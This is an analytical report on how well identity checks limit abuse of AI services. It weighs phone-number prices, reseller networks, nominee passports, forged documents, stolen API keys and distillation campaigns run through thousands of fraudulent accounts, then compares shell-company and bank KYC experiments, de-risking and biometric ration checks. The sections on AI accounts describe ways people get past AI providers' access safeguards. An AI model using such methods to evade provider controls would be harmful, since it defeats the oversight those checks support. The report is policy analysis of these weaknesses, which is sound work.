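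Russia banned the registration of accounts on behalf of third parties, and from September 2025 sellers of phone numbers for account verification stopped offering Russian numbers. Sellers operating from Russia kept offering numbers from other countries. In April 2025, Britain passed a law against SIM farms, the racks of SIM cards that supply verification codes. If the law raises the price of British numbers, buyers who can use any country's number will presumably switch to the next cheapest.

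The argument fails when the buyer needs a number from a particular country. WhatsApp and Telegram show a user's phone number to other people, so a campaign to influence an election needs local numbers. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the average price of a verification code rose by 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. The study found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can post about another's politics. An AI account is more like a Facebook account, because only the company sees the number.

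Buyers can also save money by using one phone number for several accounts. In the simplest model in *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026), a phone number costs K and can serve up to m accounts, and each account costs a further c. A buyer who wants g accounts pays K × g/m + c × g, with g/m rounded up to a whole number, whereas a company that assumes one number per account would estimate (K + c) × g.

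Suppose a phone number costs $3, each account costs another 50 cents, and the company allows three accounts per number, as OpenAI does. If the company assumes that each account needs its own number, it would expect 20,000 accounts to cost $70,000. The buyer needs only 6,667 numbers and pays about $30,000. Maleki and colleagues used published prices for phone verification and found that per-account estimates overstated the real cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

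If the price of a phone number rises by $3, an honest person with one account pays $3 more, but a bulk buyer who registers three accounts per number pays only $1 more per account. Limiting each number to one account would remove the buyer's saving without charging the honest person more, but it would also turn away the second person in any household that shares a phone. A limit of three or four might be a fair compromise. Maleki and colleagues cite an earlier study of Google accounts in which 58% of abusive accounts used numbers shared by five or more accounts.

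### AI accounts by the thousand

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They wanted to train their own models on the answers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

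Anthropic said it had since tightened verification for educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, because fraudsters most often used these routes to set up accounts. The cybersecurity gates face the same risk as the security research programmes, because special treatment for researchers attracts people who pretend to be researchers.

The networks described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) handled far more traffic. Anthropic attributed the largest campaign, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July, to operators affiliated with the Chinese technology group Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts carried nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. Some of these accounts also carried requests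 from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so competing companies were using the same middlemen.

Moonshot used 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, even though phone codes cost more in Japan than anywhere else in the table. An account's apparent location is weak evidence of where its phone number came from or who is using it.

Anthropic made these counts and attributions itself and uses them to argue for export controls that it has long supported. It can also count only the networks it has found. Still, there were enough accounts that a modest error in the count would not change the overall conclusion.

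### The reseller in the middle

Most people who buy from resellers are probably not attackers. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, describes a market that serves students, professors, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI laboratories. Sellers typically charge one yuan for a dollar's worth of use, 70% to 90% below the official price. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) traces the market's growth to regional restrictions and notes that many papers at the main AI conferences come from places where the strongest models are not on sale.

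Chinese resellers of American AI models barely hide their trade. An occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing's university district told The Information that six of its about 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other American models (*How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, found such resellers advertising openly and taking payment in yuan. Okta, which sells login security, judged in *Free tokens for sale* that the Chinese-language trade is larger than the equivalent among English-speaking criminals.

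In Qian's account, hardly anyone runs the whole reselling business. Some firms supply phone numbers or payment cards, others gather accounts, and the reseller deals with customers, who may resell the service in turn. When an AI company bans one reseller's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and a replacement can start within hours.

A reseller also prevents an identity check from linking requests to the people who make them. The check gives the AI company the name of whoever opened the account, but the requests come from dozens or hundreds of other people, and all the company sees is the reseller's server. If one of those customers asks for a PHP exploit, the person named on the account may know nothing about it. OpenAI's limit of one verified account per person doesn't help, since a reseller needs only one account to serve many customers.

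Buying through a reseller has drawbacks for attackers as well as students. The reseller can read everything that passes through and may keep or sell it. Customers also can't be sure which model they are using. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers in which a service sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% for the real model. An attacker who pays for the strongest available model to write an exploit may get a much weaker one.

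### What a document and a selfie add

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government ID and a live selfie. *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* (Osawa) reported at the time that the checks could end the arrangements Chinese businesses had been using to access Claude. Sellers responded with forged documents and nominees.

Forgery seems to work less well than using a nominee. Antipov (2026) reports in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, an article on a Russian security news site, that Chinese forum users complain about the quality of AI-made documents and warn that the services selling them may steal customers' photographs. According to Persona figures that Antipov cites, the company's systems rejected more than 27 million selfies across many industries as fraudulent in the first half of 2026. About three-quarters of these attempts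 involved no AI-generated image, so a lot of crude fraud fails. These figures can't show how often nominees succeed, because a nominee's face and passport are both genuine.

Qian, drawing on informal conversations and desk research, writes that agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit nominees. Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's irises so that each person can register only once, is a better-documented precedent. Dealers in Cambodia and Kenya collected iris scans, which then sold for under $30.

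By November the press had found asking prices for Claude accounts. Antipov reports that HK01, a Hong Kong news outlet, found advertisements for accounts registered to Indonesians at 350 to 2,400 yuan (very roughly $50 to $340). The sellers would not guarantee that the accounts would stay active. A widely shared story about a dealer who rode 1,500 kilometres by motorcycle to recruit Indonesian villagers has not been independently confirmed. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) puts the Russian price at 4,000 to 5,000 roubles, also about $50. According to Life.ru, the middlemen recruit Tajik, Kyrgyz and Uzbek workers on building sites and pay them a small share. Life.ru is a tabloid, and the article's only source is a Telegram channel.

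If $50 is roughly right, passing a document check costs about 500 times as much as a British phone code, and 20,000 accounts would cost $1 million instead of $2,000. But no reliable price exists. An advertisement doesn't prove that anyone paid or that the account worked. The Indonesian prices vary with the subscription plan that comes with the account, so they don't show what the nominee alone costs. A buyer who wanted thousands of nominees might get a discount, or might find that dealers couldn't recruit that many.

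Even less is known about accounts approved for cybersecurity work, which seem to have no public price. They should cost more because applicants need more than the passport and face that a building worker can lend. Anthropic's programme also requires applicants to describe their security work, and OpenAI requires individuals to have a physical security key. A middleman could write the description and mail the key. Evidence that an outsider can check, such as a published credit for finding a software flaw, is harder to supply, but Anthropic asks for that kind of proof only from organisations seeking the higher levels.

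The people who sell their identities take most of the risk. Qian warns that dealers can reuse a recruit's face to open fraudulent bank accounts, leaving the recruit responsible for the debts. Because OpenAI lets each person verify only once, a villager who sells her verification may later be unable to get an account of her own. The trade can also hurt people who took no part in it. If many banned accounts were opened with Indonesian documents, an AI company has a reason to distrust every Indonesian applicant and no way to tell which ones are honest.

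Life.ru reports complaints since late October that Claude blocked accounts after checking their owners' passports, including accounts of Russians who live permanently abroad and pay for the service. If these complaints are accurate, an émigré who shows their own Russian passport can lose access, while a customer in Moscow with a borrowed Tajik passport may keep it, at least for a while.

### Getting in without applying

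Some intruders never face an identity check, because they take over an account whose owner has already passed one. Anthropic's September publication describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. While breaking into companies, they stole the API keys those companies used for AI services. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Their requests looked to the AI company like those of a legitimate customer. The security keys OpenAI requires protect a person's login, but not an API key stolen from a company's software.

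People can also apply with stolen records. Anthropic describes a hacking operation, which it links to Russian espionage, that broke into a North African government's technology authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records and the registration data of more than half a million companies. Nobody has reported that the hackers used these records to open AI accounts. But a company register contains exactly the details that OpenAI's check on organisations asks for, so anyone with a stolen copy could fill in the form correctly for a real firm without its knowledge. Control of the firm's email domain and sign-in system would then be better evidence that an applicant represents the firm than details that match the register.

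Other applicants don't need stolen records or nominees. An intelligence officer can use a government-issued cover identity, and a criminal can apply through a company that hides its real owner. Anyone can avoid the identity check by downloading an open-weight model instead.

### What the defenders of checks can answer

Supporters of identity checks can argue that even imperfect checks raise the price of an account from ten cents to something like $50. That ends a lot of abuse that relies on cheap accounts, such as spam and the farming of free trials. The deterrent grows with the number of accounts a person needs. Someone who wants 20,000 accounts needs a million dollars and 20,000 people willing to show their faces for the checks. But a ransomware gang that wants a single exploit needs only one account, and can easily afford $50.

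The price of an account also matters less than how long it lasts. At the rate of Alibaba's busiest day, a $50 account that survived for a month would add about a fifth of a cent to each exchange. A ban after one day would raise that to nearly six cents. Document checks and quick bans strengthen each other, because without the checks a banned user can return for the price of another phone code, and without quick bans a reseller can spread the cost of a nominee over tens of thousands of exchanges.

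Documents can also help investigators connect accounts. Anthropic traced the February campaigns partly through shared payment methods, synchronised timing and technical data that matched the public profiles of laboratory staff. With identity records, it could also notice the same face on two passports, or 200 new users from one rural district who all suddenly started asking about software flaws. Because a nominee is a real person, police can find them and ask who paid them. This is more promising in countries where the local police will cooperate with an American company. In September Persona introduced a way to re-examine suspicious checks after the applicant has passed, but it is not known whether Anthropic uses it.

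Enforcement seems to disrupt some access from China. In *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* (2026), WIRED reported frequent complaints from Chinese users that Claude had suspended them without warning, despite their precautions. But the resellers in Beijing were still in business six months after the ID checks began. Anthropic asks only some users for documents, so this shows only that a partial check did not close the market. The company's figures for fraudulent accounts don't separate those that passed a document check from those that never faced one.

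The best evidence for restricting access comes from Anthropic's most tightly restricted models. Its September publication, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports attempts to copy its generally available models but none to copy Mythos 5 or its preview version, which only approved partners could use. Zhipu, a Chinese laboratory, tried to extract the cyber skills of the public model Fable but gave up because of its safeguards. It then turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model that it considered less protected. This supports putting safeguards on the model itself, which work regardless of who the user is.

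Mythos's record is encouraging, but Anthropic had chosen each partner organisation individually, so nominees could not apply on someone else's behalf. Since October, individuals have been able to apply for the model with a passport, a selfie and an account of their work. Because applicants must describe their work, middlemen now have a reason to recruit people who know something about security.

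## Has identity checking in finance stopped criminals?

Banks, and the firms that set up companies for clients, were dealing with nominees long before Claude accounts existed. Governments have spent more than 30 years making these firms check who their customers are, so finance should offer evidence of whether such checks work. Court cases and leaks are a poor guide because they reveal only the schemes that failed. Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, tested the checks more directly by writing to thousands of firms as customers who wanted secrecy and recording what proof of identity each firm asked for.

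### What the rules require

More than 180 countries have committed to the rules set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). Governments write the rules into national law, and banks and other firms do the checking. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) point out in *Behavioral Institutionalism* that if these firms don't assess the customer, nobody else will.

When the customer is a company, a bank must identify its beneficial owner, meaning the person who really controls it. This matters most for shell companies, which have no business operations but can hold bank accounts and property. Anyone can set one up online for as little as a few hundred dollars. Most serve legal purposes, but if the firm that sold the company never recorded the owner, police who trace stolen money to it can't find out who controls it.

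FATF also tells firms to take a "risk-based approach", which means checking riskier customers more closely. A teacher opening an account for her salary needs only a basic check. Someone who arrives with a suitcase of cash may be honest too, but the bank should ask where the money came from and report the visit. Other warning signs include links to a very corrupt country and an offer to pay extra for less paperwork. The bank is supposed to check such customers more closely and refuse them only if necessary. AI companies do something similar when they ask for stronger evidence before giving access to more powerful tools.

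### Twenty-one invented consultants

In 2011 and 2012 the researchers posed as 21 invented consultants and asked for shell companies. They sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 180 countries, according to *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, Zimmerman's summary for a network of researchers who run such experiments. The team's own publications give slightly different totals. The team used Google searches to find the firms, which were lawyers, accountants and specialists who set up companies for clients.

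Each consultant wanted to reduce taxes, limit liability and keep the business confidential, all of which are legal. Nearly every email also asked which identity documents the firm needed. A firm broke the international standard only if it was willing to set up the company without proper proof of identity.

*Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes how the researchers varied the emails at random, as in a drug trial. The ordinary customer came from a small, rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden. The corruption-risk customer came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. The terrorism-risk customer was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who lived in Saudi Arabia and worked for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned the FATF rule, warned of penalties or offered to pay more for secrecy. The team used email accounts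 registered to phone numbers bought in an African country and hid its location behind proxy servers, much the same tools that sellers of fake accounts use.

About 48% of the replies did not ask for proper identification, which the researchers defined as a certified copy of a government photo ID. About 22% asked for no identity document at all. One firm offered to register a terrorism-risk customer's company anonymously for an extra $25.

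Those percentages include refusals among the replies. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for 7,146 of the emails, which received 2,781 replies. Firms turned the customer down in 747 of these. In the other 2,034, where firms were willing to do business, they asked for no document in 616 (30%) and for a certified copy in only about a third.

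### Counting emails or counting replies

The measured effect of a suspicious profile depends on the denominator. The table compares ordinary and terrorism-risk requests outside the main American sample, using the counts Zimmerman reproduces.

| | Ordinary request | Terrorism-risk request |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 1,118 | 425 |
| Replies | 616 (55%) | 178 (42%) |
| No identity document required | 97 | 23 |
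| – share of emails | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| – share of replies | 15.7% | 12.9% |
| Certified document required | 211 | 65 |
| – share of emails | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| – share of replies | 34.3% | 36.5% |
| Refused | 124 | 43 |
| – share of emails | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| – share of replies | 20.1% | 24.2% |

The terrorism-risk customer would need to email about 18 firms to get one offer of an anonymous company, compared with 11 or 12 for the ordinary customer. The gap is smaller among firms that replied, because much of it came from firms that never answered. Firms asked the terrorism-risk customer for certified documents less often per email than the ordinary customer, but slightly more often per reply.

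The count per email is the fairer test of the wording's effect, because the researchers assigned the wording at random to all the firms. Firms that answer a suspicious email may differ from those that ignore it, so the groups compared in the count per reply may no longer be alike. The count per reply is closer to the question behind the risk-based approach, which is whether firms that deal with risky customers check them more closely. They seem to hardly do so. With only 178 replies to the terrorism-risk emails, chance could easily explain the differences per reply.

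A firm might also have stayed silent because it sensed danger. To test this, the researchers sent a harmless message to firms that had ignored every earlier email, asking only whether they were still in business. Outside the United States, 91% ignored that too, so most of the silence was unrelated to risk. But firms ignored the terrorism-risk emails 13 percentage points more often than the ordinary ones, and because the wording was assigned at random, the profile must have caused nearly all of that difference. A real Lebanese consultant to a charity would presumably have been ignored just as often.

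### Rich countries did worse

By Zimmerman's count, only nine of the 1,722 firms in the American sample asked for what the rules required. More than three-quarters of the emails to them got no answer. Of the American firms that did answer, 41.5% asked for no identity document, compared with 16.5% elsewhere.

On average, a customer would have to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to get an anonymous company, compared with 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered one. When an American radio journalist tried in 2012, a firm in Belize followed the identity rule, but one in Delaware sold him a company without asking any questions, according to Good Authority's *For research we pretended to be crooks and terrorists*.

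There were exceptions, and Kenya had the worst record. The ranking of individual countries is also shaky, because some received as few as 25 emails. If firms in a country offered anonymity 8% of the time, there would still be about a one in eight chance that 25 emails produced no such offers.

Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain why firms failed to check identities. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) reports that about 70% of firms in a follow-up survey did not know the global standards. But emails that explained the FATF rule did not make firms more likely to follow it. Cost is not a good explanation either, since firms in poor countries often did the checks that American firms skipped.

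Supervision probably matters more. Several countries that license and inspect these firms had nearly perfect records. In the United States, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the tax authority, cut the share of emails that brought an anonymous offer from 11.1% to 7.6%. But more firms failed to reply, and hardly any asked for better documents.

FATF grades each country on how well it meets FATF's rules, but these grades are a poor guide to what the country's firms do. Allred and colleagues compared the grades on the three most relevant rules with firms' behaviour. Two of the grades predicted almost nothing, and the third explained less than 4% of the variation between firms.

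### Real companies ask for bank accounts

The researchers then turned to banks, which face closer supervision and much larger fines. This time nothing in the emails was false, partly because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime. The team legally set up about a dozen companies, staff wrote under their own names, and the stated revenues came from one researcher's research grants. Some companies were in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. Others were in places chosen to worry a bank, such as Bangladesh and Papua New Guinea because of corruption, or the British Virgin Islands and Seychelles because of tax evasion. The team chose Pakistan for its terrorism risk and formed a trust there, but was still waiting for a company after two years.

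Researchers sent about 5,000 banks 15,563 emails asking for a corporate account and received 3,532 replies. Here too, most banks answered none of the emails. About three-quarters had not answered a harmless email sent beforehand. The researchers phoned 95 of these banks and could not reach most of them on the numbers listed on their websites.

Before the experiment, the team asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the results, and most of the scholars' predictions were that banks would react strongly to risk. But *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman's summary of the article for the American Journal of Political Science, reports that banks "only marginally differentiated", if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies. The abstract published with their replication data is slightly more favorable to the banks, describing them as "moderately responsive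 to risk" but the effects as small.

According to the 2021 conference draft, when banks did react, companies linked to Pakistan and companies whose owner refused to be identified got more refusals and fewer offers of any kind. Banks did not demand better proof from these companies, although the risk-based approach asks banks to investigate before deciding whether to accept a company.

The researchers attribute this to routine. Large banks write checklists and standard replies so that staff in different branches treat customers alike. Employees can follow a checklist to collect a passport, but it doesn't help them much in judging whether a consultancy in Bangladesh is a plausible business. Greed doesn't explain the pattern well, because a company with $30 million in business got the same treatment as one with $500,000.

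In about a third of the replies that requested identity documents, banks also did not specify that the documents had to belong to the company's real owner. A hired representative could have sent their own passport, and the bank would have had a genuine document from someone who did not control the company.

The banks that sent encouraging emails had not yet opened accounts, and some might have asked harder questions before accepting any money. The experiment measures only how a bank responds to a stranger, which is the first part of its work.

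### Ten years later

In 2020 and 2021 the team repeated the shell-company study with about 5,400 emails. Since the first study, countries had tightened their laws, especially around 2012 and 2013, and Britain and the European Union had promoted public registers of companies' real owners. In 2016 journalists had also published the Panama Papers, files leaked from Mossack Fonseca, a law firm that had sold shell companies around the world and later closed.

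Findley, Gullo and colleagues found no sign that firms had become more careful.

| Share of all emails | 2011–12 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified identity document required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Uncertified document accepted | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No document required | 8.7% | 10.0% |

Among the firms that replied, the share asking for certified proof fell from about a quarter to about a seventh. But refusals rose, so the results do not show that firms were more willing to deal with strangers in general. The researchers are cautious about the comparison because the second study used a more demanding search for firms and the industry had changed. A customer needed about 10 emails to get an anonymous company, down from 11, a difference too small to mean much.

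The public registers could not have improved these results, because the experiment counted only requests for identity documents. The researchers also doubt the registers' reliability. At the time, the British register accepted whatever people declared and listed an owner called Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". A 2021 US law would have made most small companies report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

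Officials had reached similar conclusions. In 2019 David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, spoke of a "100% failure rate" in the preventive measures expected of banks and complained of box-ticking. In February, FATF (2026) announced that its latest country assessments place more emphasis on results. In June, FATF (2026) listed putting the risk-based approach into practice as one of the objectives of its new president, Giles Thomson.

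### How much criminal money do authorities catch?

Critics of these rules often cite the share of criminal money that governments seize. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals had about $1.6 trillion available to launder in 2009, or 2.7% of the world economy. It estimated that governments seized or froze less than 1% of that money, and probably around 0.2%. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that authorities in the EU froze about 2.2% of criminal proceeds and finally confiscated 1.1%. In 2023 it still put the share confiscated below 2%.

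Each estimate divides money seized by money that criminals are thought to have made. Governments keep records of seizures, though many are incomplete. Nobody keeps records of criminal income, so researchers calculate it from other estimates, such as the quantity and price of drugs sold. The UN office put the money available to launder at 2.1% to 4% of the world economy. With the same seizures, the share caught would be nearly twice as high if the true figure were 2.1% rather than 4%. Even a much larger error would not change the conclusion that authorities catch very little.

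A low seizure rate does not show that identity checks deter nobody. If a bank turns a drug dealer away, the authorities seize nothing, so perfect checks at every bank could produce a seizure rate of zero. Seizures also depend on police, prosecutors and courts, who may lack the staff to follow up a good report from a bank. The rate also leaves out crimes that people did not commit because they saw no safe way to keep the profit. The commission that professional launderers charge would be a better measure, because a higher commission makes crime less profitable. It would be similar to the price of a Claude account verified with an Indonesian passport, and just as hard to collect honestly.

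Researchers can measure some effects of strict enforcement, though not on crime itself. Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume (2026), in *The Weight of Compliance*, studied what happened when American authorities became stricter about money laundering. Costs rose most for small banks, which shrank in the counties most exposed to laundering while large banks grew. Overall lending did not fall more in those counties than elsewhere, and the number of small businesses, local wages and property prices all rose. This is some evidence that enforcement does more than create paperwork, but wages and property prices can rise for many reasons, and they do not measure how many criminals gave up.

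### What carries over to AI

The most startling failure in the shell-company study was sellers who asked for no identification. This is unlikely when customers sign up directly with an AI company, where no salesperson can waive the passport requirement for $25. Resellers of AI access are the closest match to the careless company sellers, because they profit from each customer and have little reason to ask who the customer is.

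The studies also stopped at the request for documents, which is about where an AI company's check begins. No one in them held a passport up to a camera, so they don't measure how well software spots a forgery or matches a face. They probably overstate how much a request for documents protects against criminals, because the researchers counted the request as compliance and never tried to satisfy it. A nominee could have satisfied many of those requests with a genuine passport.

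Banks can tolerate more mistakes in the first identity check because they see what the customer does next. Laundering takes repeated transfers, often through other banks that keep their own records, and an account that looked harmless in March may look odd by June. An AI company has a similar advantage against the networks that copied Claude, but not against a gang that needs a single exploit, so a weak first check does more damage in that case than it would at a bank.

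The finding about the wrong person applies almost unchanged to AI access. Someone who buys a shell company can truthfully supply the company details that OpenAI asks for, and a hired director can sign the form. An American registration should not reassure a reviewer much, because few American firms asked their customers for proper identification. The evidence of reputation that Anthropic asks for at its higher levels is harder to buy along with a company.

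The habit of answering yes or no may also carry over from finance to AI. Anthropic lists a country's legal environment among its reasons for caution, and an overworked reviewer could easily treat that as a reason to refuse a firm in Caracas instead of a reason to phone its clients. Someone could check for this by comparing reviewers' decisions on similar applicants from different countries. Written rules would not show it, just as FATF's grades did not show how firms behaved.

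An AI company could run its own version of these experiments at little cost. It could hire nominees, with their informed consent, to apply for access and count how many get through. It would also need honest security workers with genuine papers from Lagos, Riyadh or Managua to apply, so that it could count wrongful refusals, which the finance studies were not designed to do. When a bank ignored a company from Bangladesh, the researchers recorded only that the bank had not replied.

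## Whom did identity checking in finance shut out, and what let them back in?

The World Bank's Global Findex survey comes closer than the experiments on banks to counting the honest people left out, because its interviewers ask adults without an account why they don't have one.

### The reasons people give

Nearly 80% of the world's adults had a financial account in 2024, up from 50% in 2011, according to the World Bank's *Mobile Phone Technology Powers Saving Surge in Developing Economies* (2025). More than half of the 1.3 billion adults without one live in eight countries: Bangladesh, China, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and Pakistan.

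Interviewers offered people a short list of reasons, and most chose more than one. In most of sub-Saharan Africa, interviewers asked about mobile money instead of bank accounts, so the two columns below are not strictly comparable.

| Reason for having no account | India | Sub-Saharan Africa (mobile money) |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough money | 60% | 59% |
| A family member has one | 67% | Not offered |
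| Too expensive | 55% | 23% |
| Bank or agent too far away | 48% | 28% |
| Distrust, or worry about safety | 34% | 18% |
| Missing documents | 31% | At least 28% (second commonest) |

Elsewhere in the developing world, Klapper and colleagues found that roughly a tenth to a third of people without a bank account gave missing documents as a reason. They usually cited lack of money far more often. In Egypt, 90% cited it, and half of them gave no other reason.

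Two-thirds of the adults without an account in sub-Saharan Africa already have an ID, so better paperwork alone would not get most of these adults an account. More than 80 million of those with an ID also have a phone and a SIM card in their own name, and about half of that group say they have too little money.

Most adults without an account have primary schooling or less, so these rankings probably understate how much documents matter for a salaried security analyst.

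The list also has no option for people whose bank turned them away or closed their account. In Latin America, nearly a quarter of adults without a bank account used to have one. Some of them may have left because of fees or bad service, and the survey does not distinguish them from people whose bank closed their account.

### Why a bank drops a whole group

Banks sometimes close the accounts of an entire class or country of customers, a practice called de-risking. FATF defines it as ending or restricting business with whole categories of clients to avoid risk instead of managing it.

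Some invented numbers show why a bank might do this. Suppose it serves 100 small firms that send migrants' wages home, and earns $3,000 a year from each, or $300,000 in total. Checking the firms thoroughly would cost $10,000 each, or $1 million a year. If the bank skips the checks, it runs a 1% risk each year of a $100 million fine because one of the firms is moving money for criminals, which also costs it $1 million a year on average. Closing all 100 accounts would lose it only $300,000 a year, so the bank closes them, although 99 of the firms may be honest.

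Real fines can be far larger. HSBC paid $1.9 billion in 2012 over failures that let Mexican drug cartels launder money. Banks have a financial reason to accept the customers they turned away only if a check costs less than the customer brings in, or if one bad customer can do less harm.

The way officials rate risk makes small customers look worse. They commonly combine how likely a crime is with how serious its consequences would be. FATF has advised countries to start by presuming that the consequences of terrorist financing are severe. A $100 transfer is then treated as seriously as one of $1 million, according to the Pacific Islands Forum's *The Decline of Correspondent Banking in Pacific Island Countries* (2023), and a small country can get a high rating even if crime there is rare and the sums are modest. The ratings often rest on thin evidence. The economists Joras Ferwerda and Peter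 Reuter examined 11 national risk assessments from eight large financial centres and found that only one described its method.

### Somali remittances

Somalis abroad were sending home about $1.3 billion a year in 2015, or 25% to 45% of the country's economy, according to Oxfam's *As the cycle of crisis continues in Somalia* (2015). Most of the money went through licensed transfer companies, which needed accounts at ordinary banks. Rift Valley Institute's *Remittance transfers to Somalia* estimates that 40% of households relied on remittances to get enough food.

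Barclays, the last of the global banks to serve these companies, moved to close their accounts in 2013. The Rift Valley Institute knew of no documented breach of financial rules that led to the decision. Dahabshiil, the largest of the companies, won a temporary court order against Barclays and later settled. In the United States, Merchants Bank of California closed all its Somali transfer accounts in February 2015, after a regulator ordered it to correct its controls. The transfer companies said the bank had handled 60% to 80% of the money sent from America.

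It is uncertain how much harm followed. Reporters wrote that sending money had become more expensive and difficult, but the Center for Global Development's *If the Cost of Sending Remittances Goes Up* (2015) pointed out that nobody had adequate data on what transfers cost. People kept sending money, some of it probably through longer chains of intermediaries or as cash, which police find harder to trace than a bank transfer.

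### Fewer banks for the Pacific

A bank in Samoa that wants to send US dollars abroad needs an account at a larger foreign bank, known as its correspondent. The number of active correspondents in the South Pacific fell by about 60% between 2011 and 2022, twice the global rate, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* (2023). Losses in the seven countries it examined ranged from 49% in Tonga to 78% in Timor-Leste. The number of payments rose in all seven over the same years, so falling demand does not explain the decline.

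None of the seven countries has lost access to international payments. Timor-Leste had the steepest fall in correspondent banks but seemed to be under no pressure, so the number of correspondents is a poor measure of harm. The remaining services appear to cost more, and some come with limits on customers or payments. Small local banks have suffered most, and two in Tonga lost their dollar accounts.

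The World Bank's *Safeguarding Financial Lifelines in the Pacific* (2025) reports that a study for the region's governments found banks left more because the markets were so small than because of rules against financial crime. Tuvalu, for example, has about 11,000 people, and better compliance would not make it a large market. Eight countries have joined a $77 million project that may lead them to pool their payments, so that together they bring a foreign bank enough business to justify its costs.

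An AI company faces similar fixed costs. Keeping a current template for a country's identity card is easier to justify for Brazil than for Tuvalu, even if applicants from both countries are equally honest.

### Fingerprints at the ration shop

The closures for Somalia and the Pacific don't show what would have happened if banks had stayed. A reform in the Indian state of Jharkhand gives a better comparison, although it concerned food rather than finance.

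India's government sells heavily subsidised grain through local ration shops. Shopkeepers had long been able to record sales to people who never came and sell that grain at the market price. From 2016, Jharkhand gave the shops machines that checked customers' fingerprints against Aadhaar, India's national biometric ID system. To study the change, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025, *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*) arranged with the state for 87 of 132 sub-districts, chosen at random, to get the machines first. The region had about 15 million recipients.

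In this first phase, the machines did not measurably reduce theft. A fingerprint proves that somebody came to the shop, but not that the shopkeeper handed over the full ration. The average household received as much grain as before but spent somewhat more time and money collecting it. Nearly a quarter of households had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card, and they lost about 10% of their benefits.

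The second phase began in July 2017, when the state started using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send. Suppose a shop received 1,000 kilograms and the machine recorded sales of 800. The state would assume that the other 200 kilograms were still in stock and send only 800 the next month. If the shopkeeper had sold the missing grain, or had given it to people whose fingerprints the machine could not read, the shop would have 800 kilograms for customers entitled to 1,000.

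Theft fell sharply, but so did the rations that genuine recipients got. Between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reform. Muralidharan and his co-authors attribute most of the harm to how the state managed the change. The deductions included stock that had gone missing before anyone was tracking it, so recipients got smaller rations because of thefts months earlier.

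The economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors argued in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that early summaries of the research wrongly implied that there was experimental evidence for a fall in theft. They were right about the experiment. Theft fell only in the later phase, and the evidence for this comes from comparing shops before and after the deductions started. The comparison is informative because the drop was large and coincided with the deductions, but it is weaker evidence than random assignment would provide.

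The randomised phase most resembles adding an ID check to an existing service. Fraud continued at a step the machine did not cover, while the burden fell on people whose records were incomplete. Jharkhand could have reduced that burden by linking the missing ID numbers before it made fingerprint checks compulsory.

### Small accounts with light checks

One remedy for exclusion is tiered KYC, which pairs lighter identity checks with tighter account limits. Nigeria's central bank introduced three tiers in 2013. For the lowest, customers gave a name, photograph, birth date, address and phone number, but did not need documents to prove them. These accounts could hold only a small balance, now limited to 300,000 naira (roughly $200). The top tier requires full identification and has no balance limit.

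The lighter paperwork did not bring in many new customers. About 44% of Nigerian adults had an account in 2014, 40% in 2017 and 45% in 2021, according to earlier rounds of the Findex survey. The share passed 60% only in the 2024 round, after payment firms such as OPay and Moniepoint had built networks of agents in markets and villages. This fits another finding from that round, that 47% of Nigerians without an account said the nearest bank was too far away.

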